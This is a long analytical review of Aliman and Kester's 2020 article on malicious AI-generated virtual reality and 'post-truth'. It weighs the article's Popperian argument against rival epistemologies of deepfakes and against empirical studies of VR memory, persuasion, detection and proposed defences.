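# Aliman and Kester's "Facing Immersive 'Post-Truth' in AIVR?" (2020)

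## The article's question and its account of perception

*Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* is a nine-page article that Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester published in the journal *Philosophies* on 15 December 2020. It addresses the fear that malicious people could combine virtual reality (VR) with AI to build fake worlds so convincing that a society could no longer tell what was true. Aliman worked at Utrecht University and Kester at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. According to the contributions note, Aliman developed the main concepts and wrote the first draft, while Kester supplied critical reflections and editing. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment. It draws on psychology, neuroscience and the philosophy of science, and its 78 references fill about a third of the pages.

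Aliman and Kester use "AIVR" to mean the intersection of artificial intelligence and virtual reality. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media made with AI, and they include text as well as images, audio and video. Recent work such as *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on Sudan, still uses the term this broadly. The article's central term, *immersive falsehood*, combines these two ideas and means a fake immersive environment that someone builds for malicious ends. It excludes simulations that mislead their users by accident. Aliman and Kester focus on malice to study a worst case, and they expect its lessons to apply to milder cases, such as a faked video on an ordinary screen.

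In 2020 this was mostly a forecast. Criminals were already using ordinary deepfakes. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy's *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) describes a fraudster who cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. It also mentions deepfakes in virtual reality, but for non-consensual voyeurism rather than propaganda.

For the propaganda case, the article relies on a companion paper by Aliman and Kester, *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020). Its example is deepfake disinformation in immersive journalism, which it treats as conceivable rather than already observed. *Immersive journalism* (de la Peña, Weil and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea, defining it as news in a form that lets people experience the events of a story in the first person. The paper's demonstration placed participants in a virtual interrogation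 room in an offshore prison. Even honest immersive journalism reconstructs events, so viewers cannot spot a fake by asking whether the scene is artificial. De la Peña told the documentary makers Retro Report that VR "will be used for propaganda", and that what matters is the maker, not the medium.

### The wrong question

Aliman and Kester set out to answer a view from *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2020), in which the VR researcher Mel Slater and his co-authors wrote, "Society is based on the premise that sensory experiences give ground truth." Slater and his co-authors warned that extended reality, which includes virtual, augmented and mixed reality, could separate what people sense from what is real across a whole society, and that this might undermine parts of the social fabric.

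That scale has not yet been reached. Slater, Di Dalmazi and colleagues (2025), in *A multidisciplinary approach to understanding the technology, opportunities, challenges, and implications*, still found no true example of a "metaverse", a lasting virtual space that millions of people might share. Slater (2021), in *Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality*, called for empirical results on the ethics of the technology.

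Aliman and Kester ask, "Can malicious actors in AIVR exacerbate the presumed post-truth phenomenon via immersive falsehood?" "Post-truth" is the popular label for an age in which truth has supposedly been lost. They reply that this is the wrong question to ask, because people can't lose what they never had. On their account, people never had direct access to truth through their senses, with or without a headset.

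This reply is limited, because Slater and co-authors made a claim about what society relies on, and a society can rely on something that philosophers consider mistaken. If courts and newsrooms treat what a witness saw as close to ground truth, then technology that corrupts what witnesses see will do harm, whichever theory of perception is correct. Aliman and Kester accept that immersive falsehood could severely distort social life, but they object to describing the damage as the end of truth.

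### From the body to the headset

Suppose a viewer puts on a headset to watch a news report and finds herself in a city square where soldiers are firing into a crowd. Someone generated the whole scene, and no such shooting took place.

Aliman and Kester begin with the viewer's body. They follow the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that, because of the brain's anatomy, interoception and affect influence every decision and action. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. Affect is the basic tone of feeling, which varies from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to activated. On this view, the brain constructs every mental state from input from the outside world, input from the body, and prior knowledge. Feeling is therefore part of perception from the start, not only a reaction to it. The result is *affective realism*, the tendency of feelings to colour perception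 and make it seem a reliable view of the world. In the square, the real pounding of the viewer's heart makes the shooting feel real too, although her heart would pound just as hard at a true report.

She also perceives the scene through concepts that she shares with other people. The article separates *physical reality*, which exists whether or not anyone perceives it, from *social reality*, such as money or language, which exists because people share concepts and conventions. The bullets and bodies would belong to physical reality if they existed. Social reality determines whether the crowd counts as a protest or a riot, and whether the deaths count as a massacre for which a government must answer. A forger with political aims mainly tries to influence social reality. If enough viewers treat the massacre as a fact, ministers may have to resign over it even though no one was shot.

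Science offers no complete escape from this, because scientists too depend on human concepts. Barrett's example is Pluto, which exists independently of anyone's opinion, although its status as a planet does not. Astronomers reclassified it as a dwarf planet though Pluto itself had not changed. Observation is also *theory-laden*: an observer's background, hypotheses and feelings shape what she takes for information and what she dismisses as noise. Only a label changed in Pluto's case, but the viewer in the square may believe a fake report because of what she already thinks. If she considers the government capable of shooting protesters, she will dismiss a flicker at the edge of the crowd as a rendering fault. A supporter of the government may notice the same flicker and decide that the report is fake. The supporter is right in this case, but would probably have decided the same about a genuine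 report.

Aliman and Kester draw on a hypothesis from consciousness research that waking experience is already a kind of virtual reality, which the brain generates to control the body. While a person is awake, physical reality directly constrains this simulation. In dreams the constraint is largely absent, because the brain cuts itself off from the senses and blocks most movement. A VR headset adds another layer, and Aliman and Kester call the result nested. The artificial scene now constrains the viewer's experience, but physical reality still partly constrains it too, because she still has a body and is standing on a real floor.

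Researchers understand fairly well what the added layer does to a person. Slater and colleagues distinguish the *place illusion*, the sense of being there, from *plausibility*, the sense that what happens there is really happening. Participants cannot help feeling both, even though they know for certain that neither is true. This knowledge protects the viewer less than one might hope, because she can know that she is at home without knowing whether the shooting happened. The two illusions don't help her tell, since an honest reconstruction would have produced them too.

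The nested picture risks making perception in a headset seem too much like ordinary perception. In waking life, a person who misjudges a step learns of the mistake by stumbling. Inside the headset, a designer controls much of what the viewer can learn by checking. A viewer who turns around or walks over to look behind a wall will find whatever the designer put there. Aliman and Kester describe the extra layer of constraints without dwelling on who sets them, though the designer's control seems the best reason to think a faked world more dangerous than a faked film.

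### The dispute over constructed emotion

Much of the first step rests on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, about which emotion researchers disagree. Barrett holds that the brain makes each instance of fear or anger from bodily sensation, context and learned concepts, and that these emotions are not natural kinds with their own circuits. Her main opponents argue for a small set of *basic emotions*, each of which evolved because it helped with a common threat or need and has distinctive signals and physiology. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, a 2017 review, lists Paul Ekman, Carroll Izard, Robert Levenson and Jaak Panksepp among the defenders of this view.

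*Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) reviews the evidence on both sides. In studies that support basic emotions, people across cultures produce and recognise the same facial expressions, although most of these studies used posed faces. In another experiment, participants saw happy and angry faces for 30 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a neutral face to prevent conscious awareness of the first. Their facial muscles still responded differently to the happy and angry faces. In several meta-analyses of brain imaging, different emotions also showed distinct, though overlapping, patterns of activity.

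Barrett's supporters can cite a meta-analysis that found no single brain region specific to fear, disgust, anger or sadness. Basic-emotion researchers answer that they have stopped looking for one. The cross-cultural evidence for their view is also weaker than it once seemed, because American participants sort facial expressions into the standard Western categories more neatly than people from remote small-scale societies do. *The relational ground of emotion*, a critique from September 2026, also cites Trobriand Islanders who read threat or aggression in a face that researchers had coded as fearful.

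The theory of constructed emotion also has weaknesses. Words are central to it because people use them to label and group their experiences. Yet labels did not help American adults learn three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand and Germany but not in the United States. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that tested the theory with infants, which is awkward for a theory in which children have to learn their emotions. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2024) points out that scientists understand too little about how brain computations give rise to psychological states to examine the construction directly. Support has therefore come largely from studies of what emotion words mean.

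Van Heijst and colleagues propose a compromise in which basic-emotion theories explain emotion and Barrett's theory explains feeling. Barrett seems unlikely to accept it. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* reported in 2017 that she had already rejected the idea that basic survival states underlie the subjective experience of fear. Her theory is still in use, and in March 2026 *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* built a model of emotional memory on it. But the theory is disputed, and Aliman and Kester give no indication of this when they write of what "modern affective science" assumes.

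### How much of this the argument needs

The article's argument depends less on its account of perception than its layout suggests. The later case for the survival of truth, which draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch, requires only that perception is fallible and shaped by expectation. A basic-emotion theorist, who thinks fear is an evolved response, can accept that premise and will also expect a frightening forged scene to scare viewers and sway them. If anything, a universal response would make the forger's job easier, since one scene would work in many countries.

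Good evidence that does not depend on Barrett supports the modest premise. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) reviews studies in which feelings from one source affect judgements about something else. People reported lower satisfaction with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, unless they correctly attributed their mood to the weather. In another study, researchers used a task to make participants angry and then offered them a share of ten dollars. Participants refused less often when the researchers had warned them that their anger came from the task. So feelings do mislead people, but knowing where a feeling came from can prevent this.

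These are effects on judgement. Rabovsky, Stein and Abdel Rahman (2016), in *Access to Awareness for Faces during Continuous Flash Suppression*, tested perception more directly. Their participants learned good, bad or neutral things about strangers with neutral faces. The experimenters also hid the faces by showing flickering patterns to one eye, which kept the image in the other eye out of awareness for a time. What participants had learned changed how they rated the expressions but, at least in this task, not how soon the hidden faces reached awareness. This is enough to support the claim that expectation colours what people take themselves to see, but it does not support the stronger claim that affect enters perception from the very beginning.

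In their paper with Roman Yampolskiy, Aliman and Kester subscribe to the modest view "that all knowledge is fallible". But a sceptic could start from the same premise and conclude that a flood of convincing fakes would leave nobody able to tell true from false. To resist that conclusion, Aliman and Kester need to explain how fallible people find their mistakes and why forgers could not stop them from doing so.

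## The philosophical argument that truth and refutation survive

Aliman and Kester base their argument on Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting mistaken theories, never by proving correct ones. They apply this view first to the fear of a post-truth age, then to the fear of a *post-falsification* age, their term for a time when nobody could refute a false claim any more. Their argument has eight steps.

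1. Truth is not consensus, since people can agree on something false.
2. No number of observations ever proves a scientific theory.
3. Fakes that make observations unreliable therefore take away no proof that science ever had.
4. So immersive falsehood leaves truth untouched, and there is no post-truth age.
5. Observations can still count against a theory, but forgers can corrupt the observations that people use for this.
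6. No failed prediction ever refuted a theory conclusively, though, because a background assumption may have been wrong instead.
7. Forgery adds more wrong assumptions to a process that always had to cope with them.
8. So forgery slows refutation without ending it, and there is no post-falsification age.

Most of this follows if one grants the definitions. The trouble is how little the two conclusions rule out.

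### Truth, consensus and proof

Aliman and Kester support the claim that truth is not consensus by drawing on the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi's *Truth, lies and tweets: A consensus theory of post-truth* (2020). By their account, Bufacchi holds that people who think of truth as whatever a society agrees on will feel that truth has gone once the agreement breaks down. They also credit Bufacchi with a remedy, which is to use the word "truth" in a "deflationary" way. They take this to mean keeping it strictly for science.

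That is an unusual sense of the term. Philosophers normally call a theory of truth deflationary if it treats "it is true that soldiers fired" as adding nothing to "soldiers fired". On such a theory, there are truths about street shootings just as there are about planets. Reserving the word "truth" for science makes the conclusion easier to reach, because it sets aside the truths that political forgers attack. Whether soldiers fired into a crowd is a question about physical reality, and a whole country can agree on the wrong answer. Aliman and Kester do see the danger, and they say that AIVR may distort some democratic processes.

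Popper's best-known example for the second step is the claim that all swans are white. A thousand white swans do not prove it, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan counts against it. Fakes therefore cannot destroy the proof of our theories, because observation never supplied such proof.

But this asymmetry applies to universal claims, and courts and journalists mostly ask about single events. If the claim is that there was a black swan on a particular lake at noon, someone who looked at the lake then could confirm or reject it about equally well, and a good recording used to let people elsewhere do much the same. Such reports are fallible, as a follower of Popper will point out, but they can still be very good, and forgers threaten to make good reports scarcer.

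The conclusion that truth survives is also weaker than it sounds. People who warn about deepfakes can accept it, because they mostly doubt whether anyone will be able to find out what happened. Aliman and Kester concede most of this worry when they add that truth may not be directly accessible. A murder has a culprit even if someone has forged every record of it, but this won't help a person whom a court wrongly convicts.

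### How a forger interferes with a refutation

The second half of the argument rests on the *Duhem–Quine thesis*, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. Scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They combine a hypothesis H with background assumptions A and work out that, if both are true, they should observe O. In symbols:

(H and A) → O

not-O

therefore not-(H and A)

Let H be the claim that all swans are white, and let A be the assumption that the bird on the lake is a swan and that nobody has dyed it. Together, H and A predict that the bird will be white. If someone then films the bird and it is black, the failed prediction shows that H and A are not both true, but it does not show which of them is false.

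A forger can corrupt the report of the observation, either by fabricating the film of the black bird or by replacing a genuine film with one in which the bird is white. She can also leave the film alone and corrupt A, for instance by circulating a fake confession from pranksters who say they dyed the bird. People then blame A instead of the hypothesis, so a false hypothesis survives a good test.

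Aliman and Kester think that immersive falsehood would mainly work by luring people into wrong background assumptions. Scientists have always had to deal with wrong assumptions, so Aliman and Kester call the added difficulty "a matter of degree, rather than a matter of kind". They say that in practice scientists give up a theory only after it has failed several times in different contexts, or when a better rival is available. A forger would have to defeat that whole process, which is much harder than spoiling one test.

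Aliman and Kester concede that historians and forensic investigators often cannot repeat the event they are studying. Scientists can repeat experiments more easily, but they still rely on one another's honesty, and Aliman and Kester expect that many could be fooled by realistic fakes of confirming research. For historical and forensic records, they recommend looking for contradictions, and they quote Popper's remark that "inconsistency and incoherence do establish falsehood". But a contradiction may not show which record is false. In the law review article *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider two perfect videos that show incompatible versions of one event. At least one must be false, but nothing in either video shows which.

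A deeper difficulty is that, in Popper's own account, a black swan refutes nothing until people accept the report that there was one. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper held that investigators accept such reports by decision or agreement, and may reopen them later. So agreement, which Aliman and Kester assign to social reality and regard as open to severe distortion, is also part of refutation. Scientists can protect their agreements with repeated experiments and rival laboratories, but a public arguing over one night's footage has far fewer safeguards.

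Easily made fakes also change which assumption people blame first. Few viewers used to mention the assumption that a film is genuine, but now anyone whom a film embarrasses can deny it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the resulting advantage the "liar's dividend", and Diamantis and colleagues report that defendants in several American cases have already suggested that genuine recordings were deepfakes. This is awkward for Aliman and Kester, because the Duhem–Quine thesis, which they use to show that forgery brings nothing new in kind, also explains why the excuse "it's a fake" is always logically available.

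### Deutsch and the seasons

To reject bad excuses, Aliman and Kester use the physicist David Deutsch's idea of a *hard-to-vary explanation*. Deutsch illustrates it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) with the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and binds her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves and lets the earth grow cold. The myth accounts for winter, but its details are easy to change, since another god with another grievance would explain the cold equally well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm while Greece is cold, they could have decided that Demeter sends the warmth to the other side of the world.

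The modern explanation for the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and away from it for another part. This implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If they had winter at the same time, astronomers would have to abandon the explanation, because no small change would make it fit.

On this view, science is an endless search for explanations of the second kind, and the search can continue even if experiments become slower. The idea also gives a reason to distrust anyone who dismisses every unwelcome recording as fake, because the same claim could be made about any recording, just as an offended god could explain any weather.

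The test is less decisive for a single event. "Soldiers fired" and "someone forged the footage" may both be reasonable explanations of one video. To decide between them, an investigator has to check what else each implies, such as wounded people in hospitals or bullet marks on walls if soldiers fired. Anyone can check the consequences of the Earth's tilt every year, but many consequences of a shooting disappear within days, and a government may control access to the rest.

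### How much a video tells its viewer

The main rival view is that of the philosopher Don Fallis, who argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes threaten knowledge by reducing how much information videos carry. According to the definition Diamantis and colleagues quote, a signal carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event has happened than when it has not. The bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Fakes make a video more likely to appear when the event it shows has not happened, so even a genuine video carries less information.

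Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a viewer thinks it as likely as not that a shooting took place. When shootings happen, a video of them appears in 80% of cases. When they do not happen, a convincing fake appears in 1% of cases at first, and later, once fakes are cheap, in 40%. By Bayes' theorem, the viewer's belief after seeing a video should at first be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

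Replacing 0.01 with 0.4 brings it down to about 67%.

| | Fakes rare | Fakes common |
|---|---|---|
| Video appears if the event happened | 80% | 80% |
| Video appears if it did not | 1% | 40% |
| Belief after seeing a video | 99% | 67% |
| Belief if no video appears | 17% | 25% |

When fakes were rare, the absence of a video was fairly good evidence that nothing had happened. Common fakes weaken that evidence too, because viewers would often expect to see a video whether or not the event happened.

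In a footnote replying to Fallis, Aliman and Kester describe his view as that of a "Bayesian empiricist", who links science to true beliefs and their justification by evidence. For a follower of Popper and Deutsch, science consists of explanation and criticism. They say that deepfakes may empty videos of information, but that on the Popperian view this does not put truth at risk.

The footnote answers a claim about the foundations of science, whereas Fallis's point concerns what people can learn from videos. Someone can accept every figure in the table and still agree with Popper that observations never prove a theory. Popper objected to measuring a theory's support by its probability, but he did not object to assigning probabilities to events, such as the appearance of a fake video. He also wanted tests to be severe, meaning that a hypothesis should pass only if it predicts something that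 would otherwise be unlikely. A video that would have appeared 40% of the time even without a shooting is not a severe test of whether one took place, so the loss Fallis describes in Bayesian terms is also a loss in Popper's terms.

### Recordings and witnesses

Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, and Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help to keep this testimony honest. People can use a recording to correct a false statement afterwards, and the chance of being recorded gives speakers a reason to tell the truth. If viewers come to treat recordings as just another person's word, recordings can no longer serve either purpose, and Rini fears that people will then have little reason to trust strangers.

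For Aliman and Kester this is the most awkward version of the threat, because it concerns a difference in kind. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) contrasts Fallis, who describes a fall in the quantity of information, with Rini, who describes a change in the kind of knowledge that videos give. On Rini's account, viewers who once saw for themselves what had happened must now trust whoever made the video.

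Habgood-Coote thinks viewers of photographs have always relied on their trust in other people. On this account, photographs are reliable when the people who take, edit and publish them follow good norms, and people broke those norms long before deepfakes. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of the Communards' crimes. He photographed the streets and the posed actors separately, then pasted the heads of real Communards onto the actors' bodies. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" fakes. Newspapers became more reliable when journalists, and after them press photographers, made "fake" a term of abuse and built a professional identity around accuracy.

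This history supports Aliman and Kester's view that fakery is a matter of degree. It also gives them a better reason to reject the label "post-truth", since no age of truth came before the present. Habgood-Coote doubts that the term has a fixed meaning. But norms restrain people who have a reputation to lose, and a malicious forger may stay anonymous.

Keith Raymond Harris's *Video on Demand* (2021) offers another reason for calm. Harris points out that the value of a video depends on its source as well as its content, so viewers can go on believing footage from sources they trust. This is sensible advice for viewers, but Diamantis and colleagues object that a broadcaster, which can trust what its own reporters filmed, still has to judge everything that strangers send in.

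In *Real Fakes* (2022), Harris also accepts that fakes can interfere with knowledge even where people go on believing what is true. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, gives the example of Derek, a radiologist checking a batch of scans for lung cancer. A hacker has added fake tumours to all the scans but one, and Derek happens to pick that one and correctly finds it clear. Many philosophers would deny that Derek knows this, because he could so easily have picked a fake and been wrong. Matthews argues that, on one prominent theory of knowledge, the same reasoning would rule out knowledge from online videos generally. Popperians do not define knowledge as justified true belief, so they need not worry about whether Derek knows the scan is clear. They should still worry about the fakes, because Derek will diagnose the next patient with a tumour that is not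 there.

### When a difference of degree is enough

Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga (2022) are more optimistic still. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* compares photographs and videos with animal signals, which some animals fake. Harmless milk snakes, for example, copy the bright bands of venomous coral snakes, and predators avoid both. Animal signals can stay reliable for several reasons. The sender and receiver may both benefit from honesty, or the signal may be physically hard to fake, as when a spider reveals its weight by shaking a web. A false signal may also take too many resources to produce, or other animals may punish the cheat. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives and weaken some of these protections, but they think the overall threat may still be negligible.

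Their model also allows for a worse outcome. They describe insects that visit flowers for pollen, but some of the flowers are fakes that have none. If a wasted visit does little harm, the insects may do well to keep visiting even when most of the flowers are fake. If the fake flowers eat insects, a few could be enough to make the insects stop responding, and then the signal collapses. The proportion of fakes rises gradually, but at some point the insects' best response changes completely. A practice can therefore fail even when the change it faces is only one of degree. Whether it survives depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does and how easily one can check.

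Diamantis and colleagues test the optimistic view against a hard hypothetical case, "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can distinguish from genuine footage by examining the footage alone. They expect such fakes to arrive eventually but think courts will cope, because courts have always had to deal with lying witnesses. People correctly tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, little better than chance. English and American courts once responded by barring many witnesses who might be tempted to lie, including defendants. From the 1840s on, legislators dropped these bans, and courts came to rely on cross-examination and on comparing each story with the other evidence.

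They apply this to a trial over a car crash. A woman filming her dog doing a trick accidentally caught the collision in the background, with the traffic light showing green. She has no stake in the case, swears that the video is unaltered, and still has the original on her phone. Anyone could have generated the same footage from a text prompt, but it is hard to see why she would have done so and then lied under oath. Here the witness makes the video credible, which reverses the order that Rini described.

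This is the best support that Aliman and Kester's argument has received from outside their own work. Cross-examination is criticism in Popper's sense, and it does not depend on spotting fakes by eye. But it is slow and depends on powers that few people have. A court can summon the dog owner, inspect her phone and take months to reach a verdict. Even then, Diamantis and colleagues do not regard cross-examination as infallible, and their example is a favourable one because the witness is neutral and kept the original file.

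Aliman and Kester concede that slower refutation could cause serious complications in science, law enforcement, journalism and politics. With the figures used above, one video multiplies the odds that the shooting happened by 80 when fakes are rare, but only doubles them when fakes are common. An editor would then need seven independent videos to be as sure as she used to be with one. Independence matters because one forger could make all seven. If she has only that evening to find them, she may have to drop a true story.

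## Experiments on immersive deception and on the proposed defences

Aliman and Kester treat a forged scene in a headset as a worse threat than the same forgery on a screen. The obvious test would be to show one forged report to some people in a headset and to others on a monitor, then ask both groups a week later what had happened. No one seems to have run that experiment yet. In *Misinformation in Virtual Reality* (2023), Brown, Bailenson and Hancock wrote that they knew of no research that had deliberately tested misinformation in VR.

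The evidence was an anecdote from a class at Stanford. Some students built a moonscape in which visitors could walk up to the lunar lander and touch it. A sound then made the visitors turn round, and they saw a warehouse with film cameras, set lights and a table of snacks for the crew. The teaching staff found this jarring, but presumably none of them came to believe that the Moon landing was a hoax. Brown and colleagues coined the word "mis-experience" for such encounters.

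### Memory

Aliman and Kester cite *Virtual memory palaces* (Krokos, Plaisant and Varshney, 2018) for their claim that VR is particularly good at producing durable memories. In its experiment, 40 people studied the faces of well-known figures placed around a virtual palace and a virtual medieval town, with 21 faces in each. Each person saw one scene in a headset and the other on a desktop monitor. After five minutes of study and a two-minute break, numbers replaced the faces and participants had to say who had been where. They got 84% right in the headset and 75% on the monitor.

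Two minutes is too short to show much about how long the memories last. When Krokos and colleagues compared only each participant's first session, the two displays did not differ significantly. The experiment also tested memory for things participants had really seen, so it provides no evidence about whether they would believe a lie.

Studies closer to news footage have found no memory advantage for the headset. Green, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Viewing mock crimes in virtual reality increases presence without impacting memory*, filmed staged thefts with a 360-degree camera and showed them in a headset or on a monitor. In the first study, 54 people watched a thief take a phone, a wallet and a laptop from a library. Shortly afterwards, the headset group answered 67% of questions correctly and the monitor group 74%, but the difference was not significant. In the second study, 89 people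 watched phone thefts in a café, and a week later their own accounts were about 90% accurate in both groups. In both studies, the headset gave people a stronger sense of being there.

Kisker, Sagehorn and Gruber (2026), in *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding*, likewise found that 31 people recognised everyday objects no better after seeing them in VR than on a desktop. In the earlier studies they review, VR sometimes improved memory, sometimes made no difference and sometimes led to worse memory than the desktop.

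A forger may gain more from a different failure, when someone remembers a scene but forgets where she saw it. In *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (2021), Rubo, Messerli and Munsch showed 19 people animal figurines as physical models, in a headset or on a monitor. Participants later misremembered 17.5% of the headset figurines as physical ones, compared with 11.1% of those from the monitor. They were also most overconfident about their memories from VR. The sample was small because the pandemic cut the study short, but Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues have since confirmed in *Was it Real or Virtual?* (2024) that people confuse memories of virtual and real experiences.

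Participants also mistook 15.8% of the physical figurines for virtual ones when the alternative was VR, and 10.5% for monitor images when the alternative was a monitor. Such errors could help a forger who wants people to doubt something they really saw.

Bailenson and a colleague had earlier tried to give 55 young children false memories. Some sat idle, some imagined an event, some watched another child perform it in VR, and some watched a virtual copy of themselves perform it. Among the school-age children, watching the virtual copy led to more false memories than sitting idle, but so did imagining the event. The preschoolers were equally likely to form false memories in all four groups.

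Adults can also form false memories without a headset. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes an experiment in which Hyman and colleagues interviewed 51 students about childhood accidents that had never happened, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. No one recalled the accidents at the first interview, but about 25% gave false memories by the third. Repeated questions can produce this kind of error, though a headset may make it more likely.

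### Behaviour and persuasion

Fakes have had clearer effects in mixed reality, where a headset adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real room. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks on 26 people wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset. The attacks included changing how products looked in a shopping task and putting virtual obstacles in people's way. They changed behaviour in 85% to 100% of cases, and no participant suspected an attacker.

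In the navigation task, 88% of participants walked around obstacles that they recognised as virtual. This is weak evidence of deception, because walking around one takes little effort and a cautious person might do it anyway. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers secretly replaced the headset's view of the room with a computer reconstruction, giving them control over everything participants could see. None of the 20 participants noticed without prompting. But neither experiment tested whether people would believe in an event happening somewhere else.

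Tassinari (2025), in *Study: Immersive experiences may influence votes more than facts do*, describes a Swiss experiment closer to politics. Researchers presented information about a fictitious popular vote either as text or in VR, and found that VR could sway votes, sometimes whatever the arguments. Because VR differs from text in many ways, this comparison cannot show what a headset adds to a film. *Virtual reality is only mildly effective in improving forest conservation behaviors* reports a field experiment that did compare the two. In a Brazilian mall, 617 passers-by saw a film about the Amazon in VR or on an ordinary device, or were interviewed before seeing it. Both versions made people more willing to support a humanitarian campaign. These experiments concern persuasion, which can happen without deception.

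In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used flat video, replacing the presenter's face, voice or both in a seven-minute lesson about viruses. The deepfakes' visible and audible faults made the lesson less credible to viewers, but they learned about as much from it as from the original. So people may take in the content of a video they partly distrust, although this content was true. The researchers collected their data in 2023, and newer generators leave fewer faults to notice.

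### Generated worlds

In 2023, the work needed to build a VR scene still gave some protection against immersive deception. Brown and colleagues point out that a film needs to show only one angle at a time, whereas a VR visitor may crawl under a table and look up. A good scene could take thousands of hours to build, but they expected generative AI to change this.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that a user can move through in real time. Its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025 World Labs released Marble, which builds lasting three-dimensional scenes from text, photographs or video that people can visit in a headset. An empty city square had become easy to make, although soldiers and a panicking crowd would have taken more work. AI has advanced quickly since then, so a forger in late 2026 could do at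 least this much.

### Detection and provenance labels

Aliman and Kester thought legal penalties and detection could help against fakes, though both might remain controversial. They considered it unavoidable that some fakes would still spread in such a dense and varied information ecosystem.

Aliman and Kester were right about detection, at least on the evidence from non-immersive media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published by Chandra and colleagues in 2025, tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of detector performance fell by 45% to 50% from its level on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

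Provenance labels rely on the software that makes a file to attach a signed record of its origin, which a platform can then show to viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A forger can also use software that attaches no record.

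Wang and colleagues want headset makers to build provenance into their platforms so that wearers can check which objects are virtual. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) proposes a way to test whether visual cues stop people from later misremembering virtual things as real. Both measures could help people in mixed reality, but they would be of little help to viewers of immersive journalism, because an honest reconstruction and a forgery would both be marked as virtual. Those viewers need to know who made the scene and what evidence they used.

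### Showing viewers their own arousal

Aliman and Kester propose four further defences, which they present as help for people who have already experienced a fake without knowing it, though the first would work during viewing and the second would prepare people beforehand. No one appears to have tested any of the four as proposed, so the evidence on each is indirect.

The first defence would measure a viewer's bodily arousal during a VR report and show it to her as a reminder to be critical. This is meant to counter affective realism, but high arousal wouldn't show that the report was fake, since a report of a genuine shooting would also raise her pulse.

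Arousal can separate false reports from true ones only if false reports produce more of it. They may do so on average. Brown and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which false news provoked more surprise and disgust than true news. But much true news is dull, and a warning based on arousal would need to distinguish a forged massacre from a real one. If it appeared at both, people would learn to doubt reports of real atrocities.

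The results of Green and colleagues add a practical difficulty, because they show that heart rate is an uncertain measure of arousal, and even more so of truth. In their first study, the average heart rate for the same theft was 83 beats per minute in the headset and 76 on the monitor, so the display made the difference. In the second study, the headset group reported feeling more aroused than the monitor group, but their heart rates were no higher.

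Some evidence supports the general advice to distrust one's feelings. When Martel, Pennycook and Rand told people to rely on emotion, in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (2020), belief in false headlines rose but belief in true ones did not. Knowing where a feeling came from also helped the angry participants in the study that Zhang and Winkielman review. But when a forged report of a massacre frightens a viewer, her fear does come from the report, and knowing this does not help her work out who made it.

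### Practice with real and fake reports

The second defence would train people in VR on a mixture of reports about real events and fakes based on plausible alternatives. Trials of such training have to test whether people become better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything.

Suppose a viewer judges 50 true and 50 fake reports. Before training, she accepts 45 of the true ones and 30 of the fakes. She is right about 65 reports in total, the 45 true ones she accepts and the 20 fakes she rejects. The table compares this with two possible results of training.

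| | True reports accepted | Fakes accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65 |
| Better discrimination | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80 |
| General suspicion | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 65 |

Both kinds of training halve the number of fakes the viewer accepts, so the two would score the same in a trial that used only fakes. The suspicious viewer gains nothing overall, because she also rejects 15 true reports that she used to believe.

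A reader who is suspicious of all reports would do even worse outside the laboratory than in it. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that misinformation makes up less than 1% of what most Americans read and watch. If 10 in 1,000 reports are fake, her suspicion would lead her to reject 3 fakes and 297 true reports that she would otherwise have believed.

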